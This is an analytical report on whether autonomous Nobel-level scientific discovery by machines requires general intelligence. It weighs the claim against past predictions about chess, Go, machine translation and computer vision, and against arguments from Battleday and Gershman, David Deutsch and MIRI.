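# Does Autonomous Scientific Discovery Require General Intelligence? The Claim Judged Against Chess, Translation and Vision

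## What the claim says and what would refute it

In autonomous scientific discovery, a machine chooses the question, forms the hypothesis, tests it and interprets the result with little or no human direction. Some researchers believe that a machine would need general intelligence to do this at the level of a Nobel prize, a belief this report calls the necessity claim. General intelligence here means the ability to learn and solve problems across most fields, including unfamiliar ones, without being rebuilt for each. In 2016 Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist and the chief executive of Sony AI, proposed that researchers build an artificial scientist by 2050, a project he called the Nobel Turing Challenge. According to Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* (October 2025), people at the challenge's meetings discuss whether such a machine must be as knowledgeable and adaptable as a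 human. If not, a machine that knows only immunology might one day make a discovery worth a prize. Earlier researchers had much the same argument about chess, translation and vision.

People who argue about autonomous discovery often confuse whether machines can make discoveries with whether they need general intelligence to make them. If a general system found a cure for Parkinson's disease on its own, that would show that machines can make discoveries, but not whether a narrow system could have found the same cure.

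### The term "AI-complete"

Researchers call a task AI-complete when they believe that only a system with general intelligence could solve it. According to LessWrong's *AI-complete*, the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with "NP-complete", a term from the mathematical study of how hard problems are for computers. Erik Mueller was using it by 1987 in a doctoral dissertation on daydreaming, where he wrote that whoever solved one AI problem could solve all the others. Mallery (1994), in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, a paper he first presented in 1988, applied it to natural language processing, on the ground that solving that problem fully would require fully solving artificial intelligence. His acknowledgements list Montalvo among the people he had talked with. The Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, gives vision and natural language as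 examples in its entry *AI-complete* and glosses the term as "just too hard". The 1991 edition said that all attempts to solve these problems had so far failed, and the 1996 edition repeated the remark with the date updated.

The original term, NP-complete, is much stricter. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Computer scientists compare these problems using reductions, which are quick procedures for turning any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. For example, a host who wants to find a group of guests, of a given size, who all know one another may have a program that only finds groups of mutual strangers. The host can swap "acquainted" and "strangers" for every pair of guests and run the program on the altered list, so a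 fast program for finding strangers also gives a fast way to find acquaintances. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP.

Scott Aaronson points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that this tied together thousands of seemingly unrelated problems from physics, biology, industry and logic. Researchers still routinely prove such links. *Descriptive Complexity in Lean* (Senellart and Gnatenko, 2026) reports that 475 of 4,795 preprints in theoretical computer science from 2025 announced a new hardness or completeness result. Researchers almost always prove such results by reduction from a problem they already know to be hard. The paper also proves 73 completeness results in Lean, a programming language and proof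 checker in which a computer can verify every step.

No generally accepted reduction connects one supposedly AI-complete task to another. The arguments for the label were looser. A 1992 encyclopedia of AI reasoned that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system. In 2003, Luis von Ahn and colleagues proposed calling a problem hard if no current program solves it and the AI community agrees that it is hard. *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, a 2012 conference paper by Yampolskiy, reviews both and tries to improve on them.

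Yampolskiy imagines a "human oracle", a function that can answer whatever at least one human could answer, and calls any problem the oracle can solve an AI problem. A problem is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and a polynomial-time procedure can convert every other AI problem into it. His first example is the Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing with a hidden respondent and tries to tell whether it is a machine. The judge may ask anything, so any problem a human can solve can be posed as a question in the test. He argues that question answering is also AI-complete, because a machine that could answer any question, including questions that refer back to earlier ones, could pass the Turing test. He then includes speech understanding, because text-to-speech software can turn written questions into spoken ones. He excludes chess because a starting position holds too little information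 to encode an arbitrary question.

The oracle is the weak point, because nobody can write down the set of things that human minds can do. Nobody can therefore prove that a conversion into that set preserves the answers. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) raises the same difficulty against an argument for the opposite side, an attempted proof that machine learning cannot feasibly produce human-like behaviour. Without a rigorous definition of human behaviour, researchers cannot prove a reduction to a problem about it and could at best check the reduction empirically. The Turing test is also too easy a first case. It qualifies because its rules admit every question, which gives no reason to think that a bounded task, such as translating a contract, requires the ability to do everything else. In practice, according to LessWrong, people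 mostly use the term to convey a problem's qualitative difficulty.

Yampolskiy's reasoning about chess carries over to discovery in one way. There is no obvious way to encode a question about the tone of a poem as a search for a drug that slows Parkinson's disease, so a machine that always succeeded at that search would not thereby pass the Turing test. But almost any question could be encoded as a request for a discovery if requests in every field were allowed, so a machine that could do all of science would be general more or less by definition. The necessity claim is therefore worth disputing only when it concerns a single discovery, or discovery in a single field.

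### Specialised systems, general-purpose models and autonomy

A specialised system is built or trained for one task or family of tasks. One example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. A general-purpose model is trained on broad data and can be used for many tasks. Most are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Researchers disagree about whether any general-purpose model has general intelligence.

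Some systems look narrow because they work in a single field, but they rely on general-purpose models. Gabe Gomes, a chemist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues designed Coscientist, which uses large language models to plan chemical reactions and robotic laboratory equipment to carry them out. A discovery by Coscientist could not show that a specialised system is enough, because it would be made by a general-purpose model with tools.

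Autonomy comes in degrees, and the goal of the Nobel Turing Challenge is research performed "fully or highly autonomously". Yolanda Gil, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, told Scientific American that the machine would have to oversee the process from beginning to end, deciding which questions to answer, which experiments to run and which data to analyse. AlphaFold does not meet Gil's standard, because its makers chose the question. Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to researchers behind AlphaFold for building the system, not for a discovery the system had made.

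It seems fair to let the builders of a specialised system choose its field, as long as the system finds the particular question within it. A supervisor who places a doctoral student in an immunology laboratory has likewise chosen the student's field, but the student may still find a question that nobody had thought to ask. Somebody always decides what a specialised system is for, so counting that decision as choosing the question would make the necessity claim true by definition.

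It also matters that the claim covers the whole process. Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI and his colleagues tested 57 AI agents and found that they completed specific scientific tasks about 70% of the time but managed a full project, from idea to written report, only 1% of the time. These figures date from 2025, and newer agents have overtaken those tested, but they show that agents can be good at individual tasks and still rarely complete a project. If each step succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of thirteen steps would succeed about 1% of the time.

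### What counts as Nobel-level

Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel committee for chemistry, told Scientific American that he judges a discovery by three criteria: it must be useful, have a large impact, and open the way to further scientific understanding. Only living people, organisations and institutions can currently receive a prize, so "Nobel-level" has to describe the finding, not the award. Mathematics has no Nobel prize, and usefulness is a poor test for much of it, but the other two criteria can still be applied to a theorem.

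Nordén's criteria do not require a new concept or theory. The 2014 physics prize, for example, was awarded for inventing a device, the efficient blue light-emitting diode. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) describes AlphaFold and similar successes as essentially computational. It says a new conceptual idea would be much more conclusive, meaning one that other people can grasp and build on once someone has put it into words, such as natural selection or Einstein's insight that gravity results from the curvature of spacetime. It is reasonable to care about conceptual discoveries, but the claim that only they need general intelligence is narrower than the claim about Nobel prizes. A drug or material found by a specialised system could count against the broad claim without affecting the narrow one.

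The criteria are also hard to apply when a discovery has just been made. RAND warns that "useful" and "novel" are fuzzy in practice, since what a research community finds interesting depends partly on taste and fashion. Impact takes years to show, so any verdict that a machine has just made a Nobel-level discovery is partly a forecast.

### Three readings of the necessity claim

On the strongest reading, the claim is that a specialised system could never make a Nobel-level discovery, however much time and computing power it had. A single counterexample would refute this. The claim is also difficult to defend for all Nobel-level discoveries, because people can find some of them by search. A machine that synthesised and tested every small molecule would need very little intelligence and, with unlimited time, would find the right drug if one existed. A defender can reply that such a machine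 did not choose its question, or that nobody could list the most important hypotheses in advance for a machine to test. The second reply has some force, but it again narrows the claim to conceptual discoveries.

A more moderate version of the claim is that a specialised system might make discoveries autonomously in principle, but nobody will manage it at an affordable cost. The comparison with NP-completeness fits this version fairly well, because a computer can solve NP-complete problems by trying every possibility, but the time needed soon becomes impractical as the problems grow. Similarly, choosing a good question and recognising a surprising result may draw on so much background knowledge that a narrow system without it would waste nearly all its experiments. One lucky success, or one at enormous expense, would not refute this version. A success at roughly the cost of a human research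 group would be strong evidence against it, and a second in another field would be hard to explain away.

Some people say that discovery needs general intelligence when they only have grounds to predict that general systems will get there first. That prediction is not a claim about necessity, and it depends as much on where money and talent go as on the nature of discovery. If a general-purpose model makes the first autonomous Nobel-level discovery, the forecasters may well have been right, but we still won't know whether a specialised system could have done it too. The practical version of the claim is the most worth testing, because it is a definite claim about discovery and can't be refuted just by imagining a machine with unlimited time.

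### What each outcome would show

| Who makes the Nobel-level discovery | Can machines make discoveries? | Do they need general intelligence for it? |
|---|---|---|
| A specialised system, autonomously | Yes | No: the necessity claim is refuted, at least in its strongest form |
| A general-purpose model, autonomously | Yes | Still open: the claim stands |
| A specialised system that people direct | Disputed | Disputed |

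The middle row needs a qualification. If a language model autonomously made a Nobel-level discovery, anyone who believes both that discovery requires general intelligence and that language models lack it would have to give up one of those beliefs. Many would presumably keep the first and grant that the model has some generality. The discovery would therefore not refute the claim, but it would not support it much either, because people who reject the claim do not deny that a general system could make discoveries.

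When people direct a specialised system, its success cannot refute the necessity claim outright, because the people bring general intelligence to the work. A defender of the claim can say that they supplied exactly the part that requires it, and RAND notes that some would regard the machine in such cases as a souped-up supercomputer. An opponent can answer that the human share was small, or routine enough for another program to take over. That answer is much stronger if people merely approved the system's own first choice than if they picked one promising result out of thousands.

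A lack of successes is also evidence, but its strength depends on how hard people have tried. Gil complained to Scientific American that large language models have drawn attention away from other research she thinks an AI scientist would need, such as work on systems that evaluate and adjust their own reasoning. If few groups are trying to build specialised systems that choose their own questions, the fact that no such system has made a prize-worthy discovery only weakly supports the necessity claim.

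## What was claimed of chess, translation and vision, and what happened

### Chess and Go

*Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) recounts that people long took skill at chess as a strong sign of general intelligence. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Ensmenger quotes the line from Simon's 1973 defence of chess research. Claude Shannon, who wrote the first article on programming a computer to play chess, had been more careful. He said in 1950 that solving computer chess would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow what they meant by thinking.

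Newell, Shaw and Simon expected a chess machine to reveal how intelligence works. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter went further in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He predicted that only a program with "general intelligence", not one that just played chess, could ever beat everyone. Such a program, he said, might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

Hofstadter's reason came from Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion, who had persuaded him that the best players do not win by calculation. Experiments showed that experts quickly recognise a position as a type that calls for a certain kind of strategy. Programs instead searched through possible moves, and Hearst argued that they would never match the best humans without a general ability to perceive patterns and recognise abstract concepts. The argument fitted the evidence of the mid-1970s, when the best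 programs played like good amateurs.

A chess program that searches builds a tree of moves, replies and further replies. Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black's best reply leads to a position that the program scores as +1 for White. After the second, Black can choose between a reply scored +5 and one scored −3. Under a rule called minimax, the program scores each move by Black's best reply. The second move therefore scores −3, and the program plays the first, even though the second might have led to a better position. The program can also save time by skipping Black's other replies to the second move once it has found the −3 reply, because that reply already makes the second move worse than the first.

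No program can follow the tree of possible moves to the end of the game. Ensmenger gives averages of 38 legal moves per turn and 84 turns per game, so the number of possible games has more than 130 digits. A program therefore stops after a limited number of turns and scores each position it reaches with an evaluation function, a formula that adds up factors such as the pieces each side has left and the safety of the kings.

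IBM's Deep Blue, which searched through possible moves very fast, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built the machine, attribute its success to chips designed for chess search, many processors working in parallel, a complex evaluation function, a database of grandmaster games and search extensions, which follow critical lines further than the rest.

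Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess. After Kasparov beat it in a 1996 match, the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that it could not learn, and that it could not say what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Davis thought Deep Blue had already disproved Hofstadter's prediction, since it could beat almost anyone. He also thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the program was weak. A year later, Kasparov lost to Deep Blue despite that ability. Davis had allowed for this possibility, and argued that a reasoner who can abstract would still be far more creative and adaptable than one who cannot. That may well be true, but it does not show that chess requires abstraction.

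Hofstadter told a group of Google engineers in 2014 that he had been "dead wrong" about chess, according to Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and his former student. He has also written that Deep Blue showed chess to be more mechanical than people had realised, a response that critics would call an example of the AI effect. The 1958 hope was not met either. Ensmenger judges that computer chess produced few fundamental insights and that its success with fast search drew researchers away from more fruitful work.

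In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and went on to beat one of the strongest conventional programs. One might attribute Deep Blue's intelligence to the grandmasters and engineers who supplied its chess knowledge, but AlphaZero was given no such knowledge.

Go was harder for computers than chess because a player usually has far more legal moves and nobody could write a good evaluation function for it. A few months after Kasparov's defeat, George Johnson wrote in The New York Times that a computer victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in a match that the Computer History Museum presents as an illustration of the rise of deep learning. AlphaGo combined search with neural networks,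 programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal values. One network suggested promising moves and another estimated who was winning. Hearst was therefore partly right, since these networks supplied something like an expert's feel for a position, though only in Go.

### Translation

In June 1952 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician, was probably the only person who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers, and he thought many of them had the wrong goal. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) argued that a machine could not match an experienced human translator without human help, "not only in the near future but altogether".

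Bar-Hillel's argument is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. His example is the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy called Little John who has been looking for his toy box and finds it. A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children, and most languages have different words for the two. English readers choose the playpen without thinking. He claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

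Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped to start the field, had suggested that a machine could determine a word's meaning from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for an intelligent reader. Nothing in the story mentions size, so readers must already know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. His second example showed that neighbouring words can mislead. A program that takes "inkstand" as a sign that "pen" means a writing instrument will be right about "The pen was in the inkstand" and wrong about "The inkstand was in the pen".

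Colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical" because the facts people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same. He accepted that sentences like the one about the pen might be rare in scientific texts, but as long as some occurred, a human would have to correct the output. Bar-Hillel (1962) repeated that the quality of fully automatic translation, even of scientific material, "will never approach that of qualified human translators".

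In his 1960 survey, Bar-Hillel said that a machine should never choose a translation merely because it was the most frequent one, since the result would be smooth text that hid its mistakes. Yet the first approach to make real progress relied on frequencies throughout. Researchers at IBM began building such systems in the late 1980s. To translate a French sentence *f*, such a system looks for the English sentence *e* that maximizes P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*), where P(*e*) is the probability of *e* as a piece of English and P(*f* | *e*) is the probability of *f* as a translation of *e*. The researchers estimated both probabilities from large collections of text, including the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. Statistical systems were useful for getting the gist of a text, but their output was often clumsy and sometimes wrong.

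In the mid-2010s developers replaced earlier translation systems with neural networks trained on millions of pairs of translated sentences. These were still specialised systems, and they came much closer to human quality. Microsoft researchers reported in 2018 that theirs matched professional translators on Chinese news. Samuel Läubli and colleagues then had professional translators judge the same output, and the translators preferred the human versions when they read whole documents instead of single sentences. The remaining weakness was therefore partly in the use of context, which here includes the rest of the document as well as knowledge of the world.

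General-purpose language models have since become dominant in much of the field. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual competition, and the titles of its reports, cited in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), show how opinion changed. The 2023 title described language models as "here but not quite there yet". The 2024 title announced the era of language models but added that translation was "not solved yet", and the 2025 title called for an end to "easy test sets".

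*REBEAL* (2026), published in November, ranks the human reference translations from past WMT competitions alongside the machine translations, using errors marked by human annotators. Its title says the human versions are "no longer the best translation". Each reference is only one translator's attempt, however, so a system that beats it may still be worse than the best translators. The title also says that automatic metrics, the programs that score translations, "do not notice" the change. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that their automatic ranking might also favour systems that generate several translations and pick one using a program similar to these metrics.

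Bar-Hillel's conclusion now looks wrong, at least for ordinary texts in widely used languages. His premise, that good translation needs knowledge of the world, has held up much better. A current language model can choose the right meaning of "pen" and explain that a toy box is too big to fit in a writing instrument. Training on enormous amounts of text gave the model such facts and some ability to draw inferences from them, so nobody had to write the universal encyclopedia. In that sense the model meets his requirement, and he had allowed for this in 1960, when he doubted that machines unable to learn "in a sophisticated sense" would ever translate consistently well.

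However, the premise is weaker than the claim that translation requires general intelligence. A system could know the sizes of boxes and playpens without being able to master an unfamiliar field, and a specialised translator might learn enough such facts from translated text alone. The neural systems of the 2010s suggest that this approach can achieve a great deal. It is hard to say whether it could have fully succeeded, because general-purpose models arrived before anyone found out.

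### Vision

Researchers at first thought they could divide vision into parts and solve them one by one. In July 1966 Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote a plan for a group of summer workers. *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) aimed only at "a significant part of a visual system", though people often say the laboratory expected to solve vision in one summer. In July the group was to analyse scenes of balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, against a plain background. In August it was to move on to objects such as cigarette packs and batteries, then tools and cups. The final goal was a program that named objects by "matching them with a vocabulary of known objects".

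This proved much harder than the timetable implied, and vision became one of the Jargon File's examples of an AI-complete problem. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, illustrated part of the difficulty in a 2012 blog post with a photograph of Barack Obama. A man is weighing himself while Obama, behind him, secretly presses a foot on the scale, and the onlookers laugh. To understand why they are laughing, a viewer has to know what scales do, that the foot adds to the reading, that the man is unaware of it and that people can be sensitive about their weight. Karpathy concluded that computer vision was "really, really far away" from understanding such a scene.

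Labelling objects turned out to be a separate and easier problem. In the same year a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories. It was allowed five guesses per picture and missed the right category about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the next-best entry. By 2015 the best networks had an error rate below 4%, while Karpathy, who had practised and taken the test himself, had one of about 5%. These classifiers were specialised systems that did essentially what Papert had wanted, with a much larger vocabulary. One of them might have labelled the photograph of Obama "suit" or "scale", but it could not have explained why the people in it were laughing.

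General-purpose models that accept pictures as well as text can now explain visual jokes like this one, but they have had trouble with much simpler visual tasks. *BabyVision* (2026) tested models on 388 questions about telling similar shapes apart, visual tracking, spatial perception and recognising visual patterns. The models were consistently weak on basic tasks that children aged 3 to 12 can solve with little or no use of language. *KidVis* (2026) compared 20 models with children aged 6 and 7 on ten kinds of elementary visual task and found that the models did substantially worse. Larger models did not reliably score higher. Developers have released much stronger models since both papers appeared in January 2026, so the gap may have narrowed.

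These failures do not fit the idea that vision requires general intelligence. A model that can explain why people are laughing at a photograph has much of the background knowledge that Karpathy described. If it then fails to follow a line through a tangle, it probably lacks something more basic, which a specialised program might well supply.

### Grading the four cases

| Task | What specialised systems achieved | What general-purpose models added | How the necessity claim fared |
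|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beat the world champion in 1997 | Nothing that was needed | Clearly failed |
| Go | Beat one of the best players in 2016 | Nothing that was needed | Clearly failed |
| Translation | Came close to professional quality on some texts | Better use of context and knowledge of the world | Mixed |
| Vision | Labelled objects about as well as people | Explanations of whole scenes | Failed for labelling, open for scenes |

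The claim clearly failed for the two games because a specialised system did the whole task, at the highest human level, before any general-purpose model could. It would also fail for translation if someone built a system that could only translate, without starting from a general-purpose model, and it matched the best current models on whole documents. It would fail for scene understanding if a program could explain photographs like the one of Obama but was of little use for anything else. Such a program may not be possible, since almost any fact about people or objects could be needed to explain some photograph.

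The unresolved parts do not count as successes for the claim either. Companies built general-purpose models because one product could serve many uses, and once those models translated well, there was less reason to keep improving specialised translation systems.

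## The case that discovery needs general intelligence

Hofstadter argued that a machine could not match the best humans at chess without abstract concepts, and Bar-Hillel argued that it could not match them at translation without knowledge of the world. Both inferred what a machine would need from what people rely on. Many arguments about discovery have the same structure. They may show that a discoverer must have general intelligence, or they may only describe how human scientists work. Some also overlook the possibility that a group of specialised programs could make discoveries, with one choosing questions, another proposing hypotheses, another designing experiments and so on. A group that worked only in immunology would still be a specialised system, however many programs it contained.

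Only the physicist David Deutsch, among the people discussed below, says outright that discovery requires general intelligence. The others either accept that a narrow system could do it in principle or say only that current systems fall short. Most of their arguments need an extra premise to support Deutsch's claim, and that premise is usually the doubtful one.

### Choosing the problem

Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, divide research into an "easy problem" and a "hard problem". In the easy problem, scientists decide beforehand what goes into a program, what should come out and how to score the result. AlphaFold's score, for example, depends on how far each part of a predicted structure lies from its true position. The problem is easy only in that everyone knows from the start what would count as a better answer, and finding a good one may still take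 a great deal of engineering.

The hard problem is to set up the easy problem. Scientists have to decide which phenomena a theory should explain and what limits existing knowledge places on it. Battleday and Gershman call these steps domain specification and constraint specification. Once scientists have done both, they are left with the easy problem of searching for the theory that fits best.

AI Feynman, a program that looks for formulas in tables of data, shows how much people can settle before a program starts. It recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a table that listed the force between two bodies alongside nine other quantities: the two masses, the six coordinates of their positions and the gravitational constant. The program worked out that only the bodies' relative positions mattered, then fitted the rest of the formula. Newton, who had no such table, had to suppose that there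 was a constant, that only mass and distance made a difference, and that a force could act across empty space. The people who drew up the table had already made those decisions for the program.

Scientists also usually reformulate a problem as they work on it. James Clerk Maxwell began his work on electromagnetism in the 1850s by restricting himself to Michael Faraday's findings on magnetic lines of force and induction. He later modelled magnetism as vortices in an invisible medium, but neighbouring vortices would have rubbed against each other. Machine builders prevented this by putting idle wheels between gears, so Maxwell put small particles between his vortices. The particles turned out to represent electric current well, so he widened the problem to include currents, and later static electricity and the polarisation of light. According to Battleday and Gershman, scientists may also revise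 a problem because a theory contradicts itself, because new observations come in, or because they cannot find one theory that covers everything they hoped to explain.

One can turn this into an argument for the necessity claim:

1. An autonomous discoverer must formulate its own problem and recognise when the formulation is wrong.
2. Doing so takes knowledge and judgement from outside the problem as currently formulated.
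3. Only a system with general intelligence has enough of that knowledge and judgement.
4. Therefore, only a system with general intelligence can make discoveries autonomously.

Battleday and Gershman support the first two premises but do not assert the third. They say current algorithms for scientific discovery cannot solve the hard problem, and they want cognitive scientists to study how researchers solve it so that engineers can build programs that do the same. They expect the early versions to resemble research assistants or first-year graduate students, who have some technical skill but need expert guidance.

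Maxwell's idle wheels are good evidence for the third premise. A specialised program for electromagnetism might have included mechanical analogies, but only if its builders had foreseen that gears would help explain magnets. But much of scientists' judgement seems specific to their field. Battleday and Gershman estimate that most graduate students need two to five years of study before they can find worthwhile, achievable problems. During that time a good adviser teaches them which problems matter, which phenomena are interesting and which explanations count. Someone who has learned this in virology would presumably have to learn much of it again in geology. This evidence is not decisive, because every student already has general intelligence when the training begins, but it suggests that general intelligence is far from enough and that narrow training might supply much of what is missing.

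The argument also does not rule out a group of specialised parts. One program could propose formulations, another could solve them, and the first could use the results to try again. The obvious objection is that the first program would need its own objective, which somebody would have to choose. Battleday and Gershman describe the overall aim of science, to account for more data with our theories, as clear. That aim is a candidate, but it is too vague for a program to optimise directly because it does not settle which data are worth explaining. They think that taste and usefulness help decide this, and that building an AI scientist partly means shaping its preferences.

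Writers also disagree about how much of science the hard problem covers. In her philosophy master's thesis, *Can Artificial Intelligence Make Scientific Discoveries?*, Lauman-Lairson (2019) uses Thomas Kuhn's distinction between normal science, in which researchers solve puzzles within an accepted framework, and revolutions, which replace the framework. She argues that AI can make puzzle-solving discoveries but "currently lacks" abilities needed for conceptual ones, such as reasoning by analogy. Battleday and Gershman reply to this sort of division that researchers doing normal science also have to formulate problems, not just solve ready-made optimisation problems.

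AlphaFold supports the argument that discovery needs general intelligence. Biologists had originally wanted to know how a protein folds, step by step. The AlphaFold team asked only for the final shape, partly because abundant sequence data could help answer that question. Battleday and Gershman attribute much of the program's success to this choice, which people made and which required no scientific revolution. The argument is weaker for drugs and materials than for new theories, because some problems need less reformulation. For example, a machine looking for a molecule that slows Parkinson's disease could go a long way without changing its goal.

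### Creating explanations

Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, holds in "Creative Blocks" (published in abridged form by the Oxford Martin School, 2012) that the ability to create new explanations distinguishes people from everything else. He counts any future artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a person. He takes his account of this ability from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people guess at explanations and then criticise them, and that no mechanical rule can extract explanations from data. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) adds that Bayesian updating, the standard method for adjusting probabilities in the light of evidence, can only choose among or fine-tune guesses that somebody has already made.

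His argument for generality runs roughly as follows:

1. A fundamental discovery is a new explanation.
2. Every thinker, human or artificial, creates explanations in fundamentally the same way, by conjecture and criticism.
3. This process has no fixed objective, and no one can say in advance which ideas it will need.
4. Therefore, a system that can create explanations in one science can create them in any field.

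Chess illustrates the third premise. According to Deutsch, every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more tightly to moves likely to lead to a fixed goal. He thinks this is the wrong approach to explanation, because a thinker's objectives are ideas that it creates and revises. He also thinks that a program made of specialised parts will not become general, however many predetermined functions are added.

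Deutsch makes this case most explicitly in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel's *David Deutsch*. Patel asked whether a narrow program trained on financial history could make a fortune. Deutsch answered that it might exploit some trading opportunities, but that most economic value comes from new knowledge, such as the idea that people would want a smartphone. "An AGI could have that idea, but no AI could," he said.

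The full version of "Creative Blocks" makes a further argument, which contributors to the forum LessWrong discuss in *David Deutsch on why we dont have AGI yet*. Programmers usually begin by specifying what a program should produce. Suppose they wanted new explanations of dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. If they listed the acceptable explanations, they would already have thought of them, so none of the program's answers would be new.

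One contributor replied that nobody needs such a list, because a program could generate hypotheses at random, work out their implications and keep those that agree with the data. This is a fair point, as the problems in NP illustrate. Another contributor objected that random generation was like playing Go by considering every possible sequence of moves. When the first insisted that creativity was just search, the second answered that this was "correct, but not helpful", like saying that dark matter is just physics. By this point they were arguing about efficiency, which matters only for the practical version of the necessity claim.

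Deutsch has a better reply. He agrees with Popper that no criterion can tell us whether an explanation is true, or even probably true. Countless bad explanations fit the existing data, so a program that checked only for fit would accept many of them. Several contributors thought he had overlooked Solomonoff induction, a mathematical rule that considers every hypothesis a computer could express and favours simple ones that match the evidence. The rule does supply a fixed criterion, and people have built limited versions of it. But simplicity may not capture what makes an explanation good, because scientists also want to know why something happens, and the shortest formula that predicts it may not tell them.

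There is also a gap between the premises and the conclusion. Deutsch argues that human brains are universal computers, able to run any program given enough time and memory, so people could understand anything an AGI could. But a universal computer can run a narrow program, as a laptop does when it plays chess. One can imagine a program that conjectures and criticises explanations of chemical reactions in a language that can describe only molecules, bonds and energies. It might find explanations that no chemist had thought of and still be unable to explain anything outside chemistry.

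Deutsch could answer that such a program would get stuck whenever the right explanation needed a concept its language could not express. This is probably the best defence of his view, but it applies only to discoveries that require new concepts, and many prize-winning discoveries do not.

His view also risks becoming true by definition. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Deutsch about a future model called GPT-8 at a September 2025 event described in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Altman imagined that the model had solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum theory, and could explain why it chose the problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence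 starts with having your own story*. That is reasonable for a language model, which can already do many other things. But if a machine built only for physics did the same, and he called it general for that reason alone, no discovery could ever count against his view. One would have to test separately whether the machine could learn other subjects, such as immunology or contract law, and his view would be wrong if it could not.

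### One brain for all the sciences

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, published an argument from human evolution in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). It describes general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, although evolution selected for neither. If no part of the brain evolved specifically for either field, some more general capacity must serve both. To show that discovery requires general intelligence, the argument would also need the premise that no other kind of system could do the same work.

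Science might need such a capacity, MIRI argues, because no scientist can simulate the physical world in full detail, whereas a Go program can represent the whole board. Scientists must decide how finely to model each part of the world and concentrate nearly all their thought on the few questions that bear on their problem, or they could spend a lifetime on irrelevant details. A Go program can direct its attention with rules that apply only to Go, but MIRI argues that scientific problems are so varied that the rules for directing attention must be very general.

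MIRI makes a related argument about planning, using the example of inventing whole-brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software. A plan that achieved this would usually involve acquiring enough knowledge and technological capabilities to do many other things as well. Nobody could list all the skills in advance and build a separate program for each. The argument is persuasive for a project on that scale, which would draw on many sciences at once, but much less so for a single discovery in immunology.

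The essay quotes a bolder remark from 2021 by Nate Soares of MIRI, who said that "good" versions of computer programming and theorem proving were "a hair's breadth away from full AGI". The word "good" makes this hard to test, as he partly admits, but a specialised prover that found important proofs and could do nothing else would count heavily against it.

MIRI suspects that a narrow system could in principle match capable humans across all the work in one hard science while lacking the basic machinery for the others, and it does not claim that discovery requires generality. But it "very strongly" expects people to build general reasoners first, for the same reason that evolution produced general intelligence so early in the history of human technology. This is mainly a forecast, though it would also support the practical version of the necessity claim if narrow AI scientists proved far harder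 to build than general ones.

The evolutionary evidence is weak support even for that. No brain specialised for astrophysics ever evolved, but there was no selection pressure for one, so its absence is almost no evidence of how hard one would be to build. Engineers can train a system on astrophysics directly. Where evolution did select for a particular ability, the result was often quite specialised. Deutsch told Patel that a wolf chasing a rabbit through unfamiliar trees relies on a very sophisticated inherited program and no creativity.

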